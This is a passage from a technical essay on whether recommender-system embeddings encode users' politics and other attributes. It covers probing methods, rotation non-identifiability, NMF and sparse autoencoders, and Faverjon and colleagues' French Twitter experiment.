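Held-out testing deals with the search more simply. The researcher finds the direction using, say, four-fifths of the users and computes the correlation for the rest. If the relationship arose by chance, the expected correlation is zero however many dimensions the search covered. The test is too easy if similar users are on both sides of the split. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a linear model trained to pick the most popular artwork for a title from the images' embeddings, and compares its accuracy on held-out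 titles with choosing at random. The equivalent for a social network would be to hold out whole communities.

Testing single dimensions can also produce matches by chance, because there are many pairs to test. Faverjon and colleagues' main comparison has twelve dimensions and four attributes, which make 48 pairs. If no pair were related and the tests were independent, there would be a 38 per cent chance that at least one pair passed a 1 per cent significance test. To allow for this, a researcher can record the largest correlation among all 48 pairs in each shuffle and require the real result to exceed those maxima.

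In a large dataset, the size of the relationship matters far more than its p-value, because a very weak relationship can pass even that test. With 40,000 users, a correlation of 0.013 between a dimension and an attribute is significant at the 1 per cent level, but the dimension accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation in the attribute.

### Directions for item tags

The same method works for items. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) looked for directions that represent tags such as "funny" or "violent". They adapted concept activation vectors, the directions that TCAV uses to represent concepts such as stripes in image-recognition networks. They trained the recommender on ratings alone, then used the tags to find the directions.

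The simplest version is a logistic regression. If q_i is the position of film i and v is the direction for "violent", the predicted probability that the tag applies is logistic(v · q_i). The positive examples are films that users tagged as violent, and the negative examples are films that the same users tagged, but not as violent. The regression excludes users who have never applied "violent" because they may not know or care about the word, which makes a missing tag weak evidence.

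Users may agree on which of two films is more violent but disagree on how violent a film must be to deserve the tag. Göpfert and colleagues therefore also trained on pairs of films from the same user, adjusting v so that films the user tagged score higher than films the user did not tag. This avoids comparing one user's threshold with another's.

In a test of both versions on simulated data with 25,000 users and 10,000 items, five of the 25 underlying item attributes had tags. Where users' preferences were linear, the pairwise version put 96.8 per cent of held-out pairs in the right order. But its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.67 with the true attribute, and the logistic version's had 0.57. So a direction can predict how people apply a label much better than it orders items by the underlying attribute. The same may be true of political directions checked only against committed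 left-wingers and right-wingers.

The pairwise version ordered 80.3 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test used 20 million real film ratings from MovieLens, a 50-dimensional embedding and 164 common tags. There was no true ranking to compare the method's ranking with.

Göpfert and colleagues also point out a limit of straight directions. When predicted ratings are inner products and violence is a direction in the item embedding, the model predicts that a user who likes more violence will always prefer the most violent film, other things being equal, so it can't represent a user who likes a moderate amount. They therefore searched the internal layers of a neural recommender, before its final embedding, where a straight direction can correspond to a curve in the final space. This raised the MovieLens figure to 82.0 per cent, a small gain that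 suggests some tags don't follow a straight direction in the final embedding.

### Finding directions before naming them

Some recent work reverses the order, first splitting the embedding into many directions without using labels and only then trying to work out what each direction stands for.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, start from embeddings that average the items a user has interacted with. If 70 per cent of a customer's purchases are typical of dog lovers and 30 per cent are typical of new parents, the customer's expected position is

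u ≈ 0.7 · d_dog + 0.3 · d_parent

where each d is the average position of purchases of that type. To recover such ingredients from the positions alone, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each user's position from a large set of learned directions. A penalty on the weights pushes it to use only a few directions per user. The number of directions can exceed the number of dimensions, so they need not be perpendicular. A language model then reads the histories of users who score high and low on a direction and proposes a name.

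The test used 100,000 simulated shoppers, each a mixture of two to six of 75 known types. The autoencoder recovered most of the types, even when the embedding had far fewer dimensions than types. The test also included largely random directions as a control, because earlier work on language models had found that random directions can do as well as learned ones. In the simulation, the random directions did worse than the learned ones when the number of directions was moderate.

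Sparse autoencoders have also found readable concepts in other recommenders. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports such concepts in models trained only on item identifiers. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025), the concepts included genre, popularity and trends over time. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the 20-dimensional item embedding of a matrix factorization.

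These methods can find patterns that nobody thought to measure, but the names they produce have weaker support than names based on a correlation with an independent attribute. A label such as "new parents" describes what the users choose, as does a name taken from the films at the end of an axis. Matching thousands of learned directions against a measured attribute would also be a very large search, so any matches would need to be checked on held-out users.

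### What the behaviour already reveals

A high correlation shows that the embedding contains information about an attribute, but the recommender can't have created that information. If A is the attribute, R the table of behaviour and E an embedding computed only from R, then

I(A; E) ≤ I(A; R)

By the data-processing inequality, processing data can preserve or destroy information about something outside the data, but can't add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the inequality to the internal values of language models. For a recommender, R has to include every user's behaviour, because each user's position depends on what the model learned about items from all the others. If the platform also trains on clicks or profile text, R must include those too.

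An embedding should therefore be compared with the raw behaviour it was trained on. If a researcher can predict users' politics from the websites they share, it is not surprising to find politics in an embedding of those shares. It is more interesting to ask how much of that information remains after training, and in what form.

The inequality limits how much information is available, but a particular method may still extract more of it from the embedding than from the raw table. In Faverjon and colleagues' data, a regression on the raw table would have 426,014 columns for fewer than 40,000 users, and without a penalty on its weights it could fit almost any labels perfectly. A regression on 12 dimensions may well predict new users' politics better. This wouldn't contradict the inequality, because the embedding only makes part of the information easier to use.

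Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting a score relative to two reference points. The floor is what some simple input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict:

U = (R²_embedding − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor)

Suppose the number of links users share predicts their age with an R² of 0.3, the embedding with 0.6, and their full sharing history with 0.9. The embedding then recovers half of the improvement in R² that the full history gives over the count. If the count alone gave 0.58, the embedding's 0.6 would be an improvement of only 0.02.

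Garg recalculated published results in which researchers predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal values of Llama-2-Chat, a language model, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A simple classifier using the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent, so the internal values added little or nothing. But the conversations were role-play written to reveal them, and Garg concludes that the scores neither show nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. The equivalent mistake with a recommender would be to test for political information only on users who share nothing but party websites.

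### Control tasks and the limits of decoding

In language model research, a probe is a small model that predicts a property from internal values. A CCA direction is a linear probe. More flexible probes, such as neural networks, can find curved relationships, but they can also learn the answers in training instead of extracting them from the internal values.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. One neural-network probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control. The difference of 4.5 points, which they call selectivity, suggests that the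 high score on the real task is weak evidence of what the language model had encoded. Linear probes were generally more selective.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly a probe can transmit the correct labels to somebody who has only the internal values. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high.

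Control tasks don't carry over directly to users, because each user appears only once, whereas a word appears thousands of times, in both the training and test data. Giving individual users random labels would amount to a permutation test. A closer equivalent would give the same random label to all users with the same most-shared website. If the embedding predicted these labels for held-out users nearly as well as it predicted their politics, its success with politics might show only that it separates the readers of different websites.

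Even a selective probe that works on new users shows only that the attribute is encoded, not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training sets to separate the two. They trained language models to judge how two sentences relate, and in one version of the training set every sentence had the same tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. If a probe can still decode tense from the trained model, the model has encoded information the task didn't require. Garg cites this work among the evidence that models need not use the information a probe can decode.

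A recommender's embeddings can contain information that doesn't affect how it ranks items, such as a coordinate that adds the same amount to every item's score. Encoding an attribute can still harm privacy, even if the recommender doesn't use it. *FedAU2* (2025) describes recommenders whose user embeddings implicitly encode gender and age, which attackers can then infer.

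## Whether a single dimension has a fixed meaning

Suppose the fourth number in every user's embedding correlates strongly with Left-Right position, even among users who were not used to pick out that dimension. Calling the fourth dimension "Left-Right" still assumes that something about training put the information there and would do so again. Ordinary matrix factorization gives no reason to expect this, because many other sets of axes produce exactly the same recommendations. Statisticians say the axes are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the model do not determine them uniquely.

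### The same recommendations from different axes

Take any square matrix A that has an inverse. Multiply the user matrix P by A, and the item matrix Q by the transposed inverse, A⁻ᵀ. Then

(PA)(QA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = P A A⁻¹ Qᵀ = PQᵀ

If the users' coordinates change and the items' coordinates change to compensate, every predicted relevance stays the same. Neither the recommendations nor the model's fit to its data can therefore show which set of coordinates is right.

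In the news-site example, for instance, we can replace each user's coordinates (x, y) with (x − y, x + y), and each site's coordinates (a, b) with half of (a − b, a + b).

| | Old position | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (left) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Dora (centre) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Ben (right) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Site A | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Site B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Site C | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |

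Ana's score for Site A was 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. It is now 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and all the other scores match too. Neither of the old dimensions puts Ana, Dora and Ben in order from left to right, but the first new dimension does, and the second measures how much each person shares overall. A researcher testing single dimensions would find a Left-Right dimension only in the new version, although both versions are the same recommender.

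The squared penalty that Koren and colleagues put on users' and items' coordinates removes some of this freedom. Doubling every user coordinate and halving every item coordinate doesn't change the predictions but does change the penalty, so training determines the scale. A rotation, however, doesn't change any user's or item's distance from the origin. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) point out in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that it changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. Apart from a change of scale, the move in the table is a 45-degree rotation, so the penalty can't rule it out. The solver and its starting values determine which rotation the software returns.

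Some software picks a rotation by convention. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, returns axes at right angles, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. These axes are normally the same every time, but that doesn't make them meaningful. Kozaczuk and colleagues simulated shoppers with 75 known underlying types, and PCA recovered at most 9 per cent of the types. The directions for the types were not at right angles, so PCA's axes could not line up with them.

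When a model has only one dimension, that dimension cannot be rotated. Community Notes, X's system for attaching user-written context to posts, uses a single factor, so only the factor's scale and which end is positive are arbitrary.

### What a rotation hides and what it leaves alone

Suppose that the first of two dimensions, x, correlates perfectly with Left-Right position, while the second, y, has the same standard deviation σ and no correlation with x. Turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new first coordinate is (x + y)/√2. Its covariance with x is σ²/√2, because y contributes nothing, and its standard deviation is still σ. Its correlation with Left-Right position is therefore

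(σ²/√2) / (σ × σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The new second coordinate, (y − x)/√2, has a correlation of −0.71 with Left-Right position. Two dimensions now correlate moderately with Left-Right position, where before one correlated perfectly, yet the recommendations are unchanged.

The dilution can be much worse with more dimensions. In this example, if all the dimensions have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other, the squared correlations add up to 1 however the axes are rotated. If that total is divided evenly among 12 dimensions, each has a correlation of 0.29. With 256 dimensions, each has a correlation of 0.06, and a researcher looking at single dimensions might conclude that the embedding contains almost no political information.

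The best correlation over all directions doesn't have this problem. If the weights w read an attribute from the old positions, the weights A⁻¹w read exactly the same values from the new ones:

(PA)(A⁻¹w) = Pw

Every direction in one version of the embedding has a counterpart in the other that gives each user the same value, so the highest correlation with an attribute is the same in both. A regression on all the coordinates, or CCA, can therefore support the claim that an embedding encodes an attribute without anyone having to justify the choice of axes. But for an unconstrained factorization, the claim that one particular dimension encodes the attribute means almost nothing, because anyone who has found the best Left-Right direction can rotate the axes until the first one lines up with it.

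Cosines are less dependable. Steck and colleagues at Netflix studied a training objective that penalises the product of the model's two learned matrices instead of users' and items' coordinates separately. Researchers can then stretch any dimension for users and shrink it for items. In the news-site example, the cosine between Sites A and B in their old positions is 0.71. Dividing every site's second coordinate by three and multiplying every user's by three raises it to 0.95. Doing the opposite lowers it to 0.32. For a model with as many dimensions as items, they found a scaling at which every item has a cosine of zero with every other item.

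Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted 50 dimensions. Three reasonable scalings of one trained model gave very different similarities between items. The cosines are unique when users' and items' coordinates are penalized separately, but they leave open whether cosines are then the best measure of similarity. One of their remedies is to compute similarities from the table of predictions, which has no latent axes to rescale. The method in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) likewise computes similarities from the profiles of users and items, not from a learned embedding.

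*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from how the embeddings are trained, and proves that the scaling problem disappears if every embedding vector must have length 1. This constraint removes the ambiguity in the cosines but doesn't determine the axes, because rotating the vectors keeps their lengths at 1.

If the dimensions can be rescaled arbitrarily, the angle between the directions for two attributes, such as politics and age, is also arbitrary. Rescaling doesn't change the correlation between users' positions along the two directions.

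### When non-negative coordinates fix the axes

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) does not allow negative coordinates for users or items. This rules out the new version of the news-site example, because Ben's first coordinate would be −2.

In that example, the constraint allows only reordering and rescaling the dimensions. Ana's only nonzero coordinate is her first, so any matrix A moves her to twice its first row, which therefore can't contain a negative number. Ben's position rules out negative numbers in the second row in the same way. Sites A and C, which also score on one dimension each, rule them out in the inverse of the matrix. The only non-negative matrices with non-negative inverses are those that reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers. Neither change affects labelling, because correlations and attribution factors don't depend on scale, and reordering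 only renumbers the dimensions.

The argument works for any number of dimensions, provided that each has at least one user and one item that score on it alone. Mathematicians call such data separable. A weaker condition, that the data be "sufficiently scattered", doesn't require these pure cases. Instead, users and items must each be spread widely enough that the cone their positions span contains, roughly speaking, the largest round cone that fits inside the non-negative region.

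When the positions are bunched together, they can still be rotated somewhat without changing the scores or making any number negative. For example, two users might be at (2, 1) and (1, 2), with two sites at the same positions. A turn of about 27 degrees moves the first user and site to (2.24, 0) and the second to (1.79, 1.34). The first user now looks like a pure case of the first dimension and the second user like a mixture. The same turn in the other direction would make the second user look like a pure case of the second dimension and the first user like a mixture.

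Political news is a promising case because some sites have an almost entirely one-sided readership. A site that only left-wing users share helps to fix the axes, unlike a national broadcaster that everyone shares. However, the uniqueness result applies to an exact factorization, and real tables can only be approximated.

Fitting an NMF also has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and training from a different random start can end at a different one. Adding a dimension to an NMF can also change all the others, whereas a PCA keeps its first 12 components when a 13th is added. A "right-wing" dimension might split into one for the conservative press and one for far-right blogs. Faverjon and colleagues chose both the number of dimensions and the method of initialisation to maximise accuracy. That is a sensible way to build a recommender, but it doesn't show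 that the same dimensions would appear under different choices. A more direct test is to retrain the model from many starts, match the dimensions across runs, and count how often a dimension with the same political profile reappears.

### Why Left and Right end up on separate dimensions

If coordinates can be negative, one dimension can cover both ends of the political scale. After the rotation in the table, Ana is at 2 on the first dimension, Ben is at −2 and the right-wing Site C is at −1. The dimension lowers Site C's score by 2 for Ana and raises it by 2 for Ben.

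A non-negative dimension can only add to a score. Suppose one runs from zero for left-wing users to a high value for right-wing users. It can promote right-wing sites to right-wing users, but it can't promote left-wing sites to left-wing users, because it adds nothing to their scores. If both sides have favourite sites, the model needs a separate dimension for each side.

Faverjon and colleagues' model has this form, with one dimension for the Left and another for the Right. They treat the split as a clue to how such algorithms represent political leaning. But NMF would tend to produce this split whenever each side has its own sites, so the split is weak evidence of how recommenders that allow negative coordinates represent leaning.

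One-sided dimensions also look less political than they are. Take five users at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the Left-Right scale, whose coordinates on a right-wing dimension are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation between scale and dimension is 0.88. A mirror-image left-wing dimension has a correlation of −0.88 with the scale, and subtracting the left-wing coordinate from the right-wing one gives a score with a correlation of 1. The two dimensions have a correlation of only −0.56 with each other, so they are not simply opposites. A user with zero on both may share nothing but football news, while Dora, also a centrist, scores equally high on both. The difference between the coordinates is zero for both users, so reducing the pair to one Left-Right score makes these users indistinguishable.

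### Choosing axes by sparsity

Sparsity is another way to single out some axes. At (2, 0), Ana's squared coordinates add up to 4 and their absolute values to 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, her coordinates become (1.41, 1.41), whose squares still add up to 4 but whose absolute values add up to 2.83. A penalty on absolute values therefore favours axes on which each user has few non-zero coordinates, while a penalty on squares is the same however the axes are turned.

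Sparse autoencoders apply this idea to an embedding that already exists. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), on recommenders' bias towards popular items, gives the formulas for a common version:

z = W_encᵀ(x − b)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b

Here x is a position in the embedding and x̂ is its reconstruction. The autoencoder computes a long list of values z, then sets all negative values and all but the K largest to zero, which gives the activations a. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, and its activation is how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. Rotating the original embedding makes no difference in principle, because the learned directions can rotate with it, but stretching it can change the directions learned, because it changes which errors count most. Since activations can't be negative, these directions are one-sided too, so Left and Right would again tend to appear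 separately.

Sparsity doesn't guarantee one direction per meaning. Kozaczuk and colleagues gave their autoencoder 300 directions for the 75 types of shopper, and it often split one type across several directions. With 128-dimensional embeddings, the median correlation between a direction and its best-matching type was about 0.35. Merging similar directions raised the median to about 0.70. In a harder test, on embeddings from a neural recommender trained on the same shoppers, the autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 types (97 per cent). Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, found 59 per cent. These are good results, but the simulation made every shopper a mixture of a few types, as the autoencoder assumes.

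### What the learned directions mean in real recommenders

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* tests a method called RecSAE on four recommenders and four datasets covering groceries, films, music and local businesses. RecSAE expands each user's 64 coordinates into 1,024 learned directions, of which only eight are active at a time. A language model writes a label for each direction from the descriptions of items in cases that activate it strongly. To check the label, the language model uses it to predict the activation in ten new cases, five with strong activation and five with none. A label passes if at least eight predictions are correct.

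For one neural recommender trained on grocery reviews, 10 distinct labels passed out of 64 tested for the original dimensions, and 157 out of 1,004 for the learned directions, a pass rate of 16 per cent in both cases. Over all 16 combinations of recommender and dataset, most labels failed. Only 8 per cent passed for the original dimensions and 14 per cent for the learned directions, while about 5 per cent would pass by random guessing. The learned directions are easier to name on average, but their main advantage is that there are many more of them.

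Three experts rated how well 100 of the successful labels fitted the items and gave an average of 3.89 out of 4, but they saw none of the failed labels. The successful labels included gluten-free baking mixes, *Star Trek* films and Korean pop music. These labels describe items, even though the directions come from users' positions, and nobody compared them with the users' own age, gender or politics.

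The reconstruction also loses information that the recommender needs. When the researchers replaced users' positions with RecSAE's reconstructions, the same neural recommender's ranking accuracy fell by 9 per cent on groceries and 24 per cent on music. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* addresses this by training the autoencoder to preserve both the positions of users and items and the predicted match between them.

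*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* factorized purchases from Amazon's fashion section to get a 20-dimensional item embedding, then expanded it into 50 learned directions. The first five directions are trained to reconstruct the embedding as closely as possible on their own, as are the first ten, and so on up to all 50. This should push broad concepts into the early directions and specific ones into the later ones. A language model labelled each direction from the catalogue entries of the items that activated it most strongly. The first 22 directions got labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which describe almost anything in the dataset, while the later ones got more specific labels.

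The paper calls six of the directions gender-associated because their top items were women's clothes, underwear and shoes, but it does not measure any customer's gender. Multiplying the six activations by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations to 50 sampled users from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52 per cent. Changes this small are hard to interpret without doing the same to six randomly chosen directions, which the experiment did not include. The paper suggests that the directions encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing, not simply gender.

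Kozaczuk and colleagues come closest to labelling users. They used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 Americans who had also completed a survey about recent life events. One language model named 512 directions, and a second picked the directions relevant to a description such as "new parents". The researchers then ranked users by their activations on those directions. The top-ranked users were, on average across two events (becoming a parent and moving house), 5.3 times as likely as users in general to have reported the event. With independent component analysis, they were 4.75 times as likely. Over the whole ranking, both methods had an AUC of about 0.71.

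The survey is an independent check, but the ranking could combine several directions, so its success doesn't show that any single direction represents parenthood.

### Disentangled recommenders

Designers can try to train a recommender so that each stored dimension follows a single underlying factor, instead of looking for better axes after training. Researchers call such an embedding disentangled.

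*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that unlabelled data alone can't distinguish a disentangled representation from one that thoroughly mixes the factors. For example, if two independent factors follow normal distributions with equal spread, the users form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn or any other rotation, so its shape doesn't reveal the original axes. The theorem extends this to independent factors with other distributions by allowing curved transformations as well as rotations. Without labels, a method can find the right axes only if it builds in assumptions about the model and the data, such as non-negativity or sparsity, and those assumptions are correct.

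Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. In a recommender, users with known attributes could supply the labels, but the labels would include any errors researchers made in measuring those attributes.

The claim that disentangled recommenders are easier to interpret had rested mainly on qualitative examples when Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* They reproduced five well-known models on four datasets and measured how disentangled, interpretable and accurate each one was. Disentanglement was closely related to interpretability but not necessarily to the quality of the recommendations. A company that tunes its recommender only for accuracy therefore has no particular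 reason to expect dimensions that people can name.

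## Experiments on recommenders that researchers trained themselves

Researchers who train a recommender themselves know exactly what data went into it and can read every coordinate of its embeddings. But nobody uses its recommendations, so applying the results to a real platform requires further argument. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti ran the main experiment of this kind on political attributes, studying French Twitter users. Earlier researchers compressed Facebook users' behaviour in much the same way but did not try to label the dimensions.

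### Personal traits from Facebook Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how well people's Facebook Likes predict their personal traits. More than 58,000 volunteers provided their Likes, detailed demographic profiles and psychological test results.

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of about 55,000 things a user could like. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they reduced this table to 100 components by singular value decomposition (SVD). Like matrix factorization, SVD approximates a large table by a product of much narrower ones, so each user is represented by 100 numbers. The researchers then predicted each trait from these numbers, using logistic regression for traits with two categories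 and linear regression for traits measured on a scale.

The University of Cambridge reported these results:

| Distinction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black and white Americans | 95% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Parents separated or together | 60% |

These percentages are AUCs, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Few users had Likes that revealed the trait outright, so the model had to combine many weaker clues, some of them odd. For example, liking curly fries correlated with a high IQ.

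Personality was harder to predict. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the correlations for five broad personality traits were between 0.29 and 0.43, so even the best prediction accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis of social media studies that found similar correlations for the same traits, between 0.29 and 0.40.

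The Likes study shows that a compressed table of behaviour can encode politics and many other attributes. It doesn't show that any component stands for one of them, because each prediction could draw on all 100. The components were also not part of a recommender. The researchers computed them only to predict traits, and could have used the Likes directly. Clark and Provost, in *Dimensionality Reduction in Predictive Modeling*, use the study as an example when they ask whether it is worth compressing such data first. That question doesn't arise for someone explaining a recommender based on matrix factorization, which computes its recommendations from the compressed data.

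### Training a recommender on shared links

In *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems* (2023), Faverjon and Ramaciotti trained a recommender on the links that French Twitter users shared, then compared its dimensions with the users' politics. The 2026 article with Cointet adds the attribution factor, a check against media outlets and an experiment that weakens the political dimensions.

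The users came from a 2019 dataset of 361,831 people who followed enough French MPs for their positions to be estimated by ideology scaling. Faverjon and colleagues selected 40,000 at random and collected each person's latest posts, up to 3,200, except for 50 users whose accounts were no longer accessible. Of these posts, 23,534,803 linked to a site outside Twitter, about 590 per user, covering 426,014 web domains.

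The recommender predicts which domains a user will share, such as lemonde.fr, not which articles, so it can't distinguish someone who shares a newspaper's football reports from someone who shares its editorials. It received no information about users' politics, age or gender, or about whom they followed.

Faverjon and colleagues fitted a non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to part of the data and tested it on the rest. They searched automatically for the most accurate combination of number of dimensions, starting values and solver. The best model had 12 dimensions and a Hits@10 of 0.35, meaning that on average three or four of the ten domains it recommended to a user were ones the user had shared in the test data. Random guessing would score about 0.0001, but that is a very weak baseline, because recommending the ten most popular sites to everyone would also score far higher.

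Faverjon presented an earlier version of the model in a poster, *Can recommendation algorithms learn users political attitudes?* This version included only users who had shared at least ten domains and domains that at least ten users had shared. That left 29,373 users and 32,639 domains, with at most 0.4 per cent of the table's cells filled.

In the poster, one of the best matches between a single dimension and users' Left-Right position had a Pearson correlation of 0.27, which accounts for 7 per cent of the variation in position. A linear regression on all the dimensions, which searches for the best direction, reached 0.62, or 38 per cent of the variation. The search itself adds little to the higher figure because there are so many users. Even 100 dimensions unrelated to politics would produce a correlation of only about 0.06.

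A correlation of 0.62 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individuals. The regression's typical error was 78 per cent of the standard deviation of users' positions, only 22 per cent less than if it had assigned everyone the average position. The correlations were higher for users whose links the recommender predicted well and for users with large coordinates. This makes sense, because a model that has learned little about what a person shares can't be used to infer much about their politics.

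### Two political dimensions out of twelve

The 2026 article numbers the dimensions L0 to L11. The global attribution factor for Left-Right position measures how far users' average coordinate on a dimension shifts across the political scale. It is highest on L4 (0.94) and L3 (0.59). For anti-elite attitudes, the highest factors are 0.44 on L6 and 0.29 on L4. Age and gender are much more weakly related to the embedding, with highest factors of 0.16 and 0.14.

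L3 is the right-wing dimension and L4 the left-wing one, although one passage in the article says the reverse. A figure caption and the results for media outlets in the same article support this labelling, as do the other accounts of the experiment. *How do recommendation algorithms learn and leverage political preferences of users?* (2023), a conference abstract, reports that a high value on L4 makes a user much more likely to be left-wing, and a high value on L3 much more likely to be right-wing. *Depolarizing and Moderating Social Media with AI* describes the two dimensions the same way.

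The attribution factor is used to find where users' politics appear in the embedding. Faverjon and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from the embedding to users' politics. They selected the users with the highest values on L3 or L4, narrowing the group in steps from the top 25 per cent to the top 0.5 per cent, or about 200 people, and plotted each group's political positions. The smaller groups were more concentrated on the far right for L3 and on the far left for L4. They were also more hostile to elites, because people at both ends of the French political spectrum tend to be. Users with the highest values on L6, by contrast, showed very little hostility to elites.

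The global factor of 0.94 for L4 is much higher than the correlation of 0.27 in the poster, but the models differ somewhat and so do the measures. A dimension that mainly identifies the far left can have a high global factor and a low correlation, and the narrowing groups suggest that L4 is such a dimension. The 0.94 is therefore better evidence that the model identifies committed left-wingers than that it distinguishes the moderate left from the centre.

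L3 and L4 were chosen by mutual information in the 2023 analysis and by attribution factor in the 2026 analysis, which makes it less likely that the choice of dimensions depends on the measure. The second analysis isn't a replication, however, because both used the same kind of model on the same users' links. The political dimensions even have the same numbers in both, although the order of dimensions in an NMF is arbitrary, so Faverjon and colleagues probably reused the trained model or repeated the training with nearly the same settings. A replication would need new users, or at least newly trained models.

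### Checking the labels against media outlets

If the labels are right, right-wing sites should have high values on L3 and left-wing sites on L4. The 2023 abstract listed the ten domains with the highest values on each dimension, and most are recognisably partisan. The list for L3 includes the conservative daily *Le Figaro*, the far-right site Fdesouche and the French services of the Russian state-owned outlets RT and Sputnik. The list for L4 includes the communist daily *L'Humanité*, the investigative site Mediapart and the environmental site Reporterre.

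Researchers who judge a dimension by reading a list of sites may see the pattern they hope for. In their 2026 article, Faverjon and colleagues therefore used a classification of 440 French outlets that Cointet and others had made from hyperlinks. For each category, they computed an attribution factor, which measures how many standard deviations the average position of its outlets lies from the overall average.

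| | L3 (right-wing) | L4 (left-wing) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest category | identitarian, 1.18 | left-wing, 1.77 |
| Second | right-wing, 0.81 | local, 0.48 |
| Third | revolutionary right, 0.32 | – |

"Identitarian" outlets are far-right publications that focus on national identity and immigration. They score higher on L3 than the ordinary right-wing press, which matches the concentration of high-scoring users on the far right.

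The differences between categories are more informative than the size of any one factor. A popular site tends to have large coordinates in an NMF because its column in the table contains large numbers. Well-known outlets could therefore score above average on many dimensions. But popularity would not explain why left-wing outlets are almost four times as far above the average on L4 as local ones, or why the three highest categories on L3 are all on the right.

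This check guards against errors in the users' political positions, but it is less useful for deciding whether L4 follows politics or something correlated with politics. If L4 followed concern for the environment, for instance, left-wing outlets would still score high, because people who care about the environment share them.

### Politics or something that goes with it

Political position is related to age and gender in this panel. Users under 30 are further left than older users and more hostile to elites. Women are further left than men but have similar attitudes to elites. A dimension that followed age or gender would therefore also appear to partly follow politics.

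Faverjon and colleagues measured these other attributes from users' profiles. They used M3 to estimate age and gender and to identify organisations, and detected the language of each biography. For occupation, they went through the 3,000 most common words and word pairs in the biographies, picked out those that referred to jobs and matched them to the official French classification of occupations. The five largest classes were:

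- information, arts and entertainment
- business, IT and administration
- elected officials and political representatives
- professors and scientists
- legal professions

In *Political bias and diversity in recommendation algorithms' representations*, Faverjon also lists five interests that users declared in their biographies: politics, academia, business, journalism and ecology.

The strongest relationships between these attributes and users' positions on L3 and L4 were 0.45 for language, 0.4 for interest in ecology and at most 0.3 for age. No occupation was among the strongest. The article calls these figures "well below" the 0.59 and 0.94 for Left-Right position, but 0.45 is not far below 0.59.

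The comparison also mixes two kinds of factor. The figures for Left-Right position are global factors, which average the shifts over the whole scale. According to the article, the figures for the other attributes are local factors, which give the shift for one group, such as users under 19. The age figures confirm this difference, because the highest global factor for age on any dimension is 0.16, yet the age figure in this comparison goes up to 0.3.

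The mismatch doesn't favour politics. An attribute's largest local factor is always at least as high as its average, so the article compares the peak for language with the average for politics. This turns out to be a useful comparison. Suppose that politics had no relationship of its own with L4, and that left-wing and right-wing users differed on it only because they wrote in different languages. The average shift for users at political position φ would then be

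S(φ) = Σ P(c | φ) · S(c)

Here S(c) is the local factor for language c, and P(c | φ) is the share of users at that political position who write in it. The result is a weighted average of the language factors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If no language has a factor above 0.45, then neither the local factor for politics, at any point on the scale, nor the global factor can exceed 0.45. The observed values are 0.59 and 0.94, so language alone can't account for either dimension's relationship with politics. The same argument applies to ecology and age.

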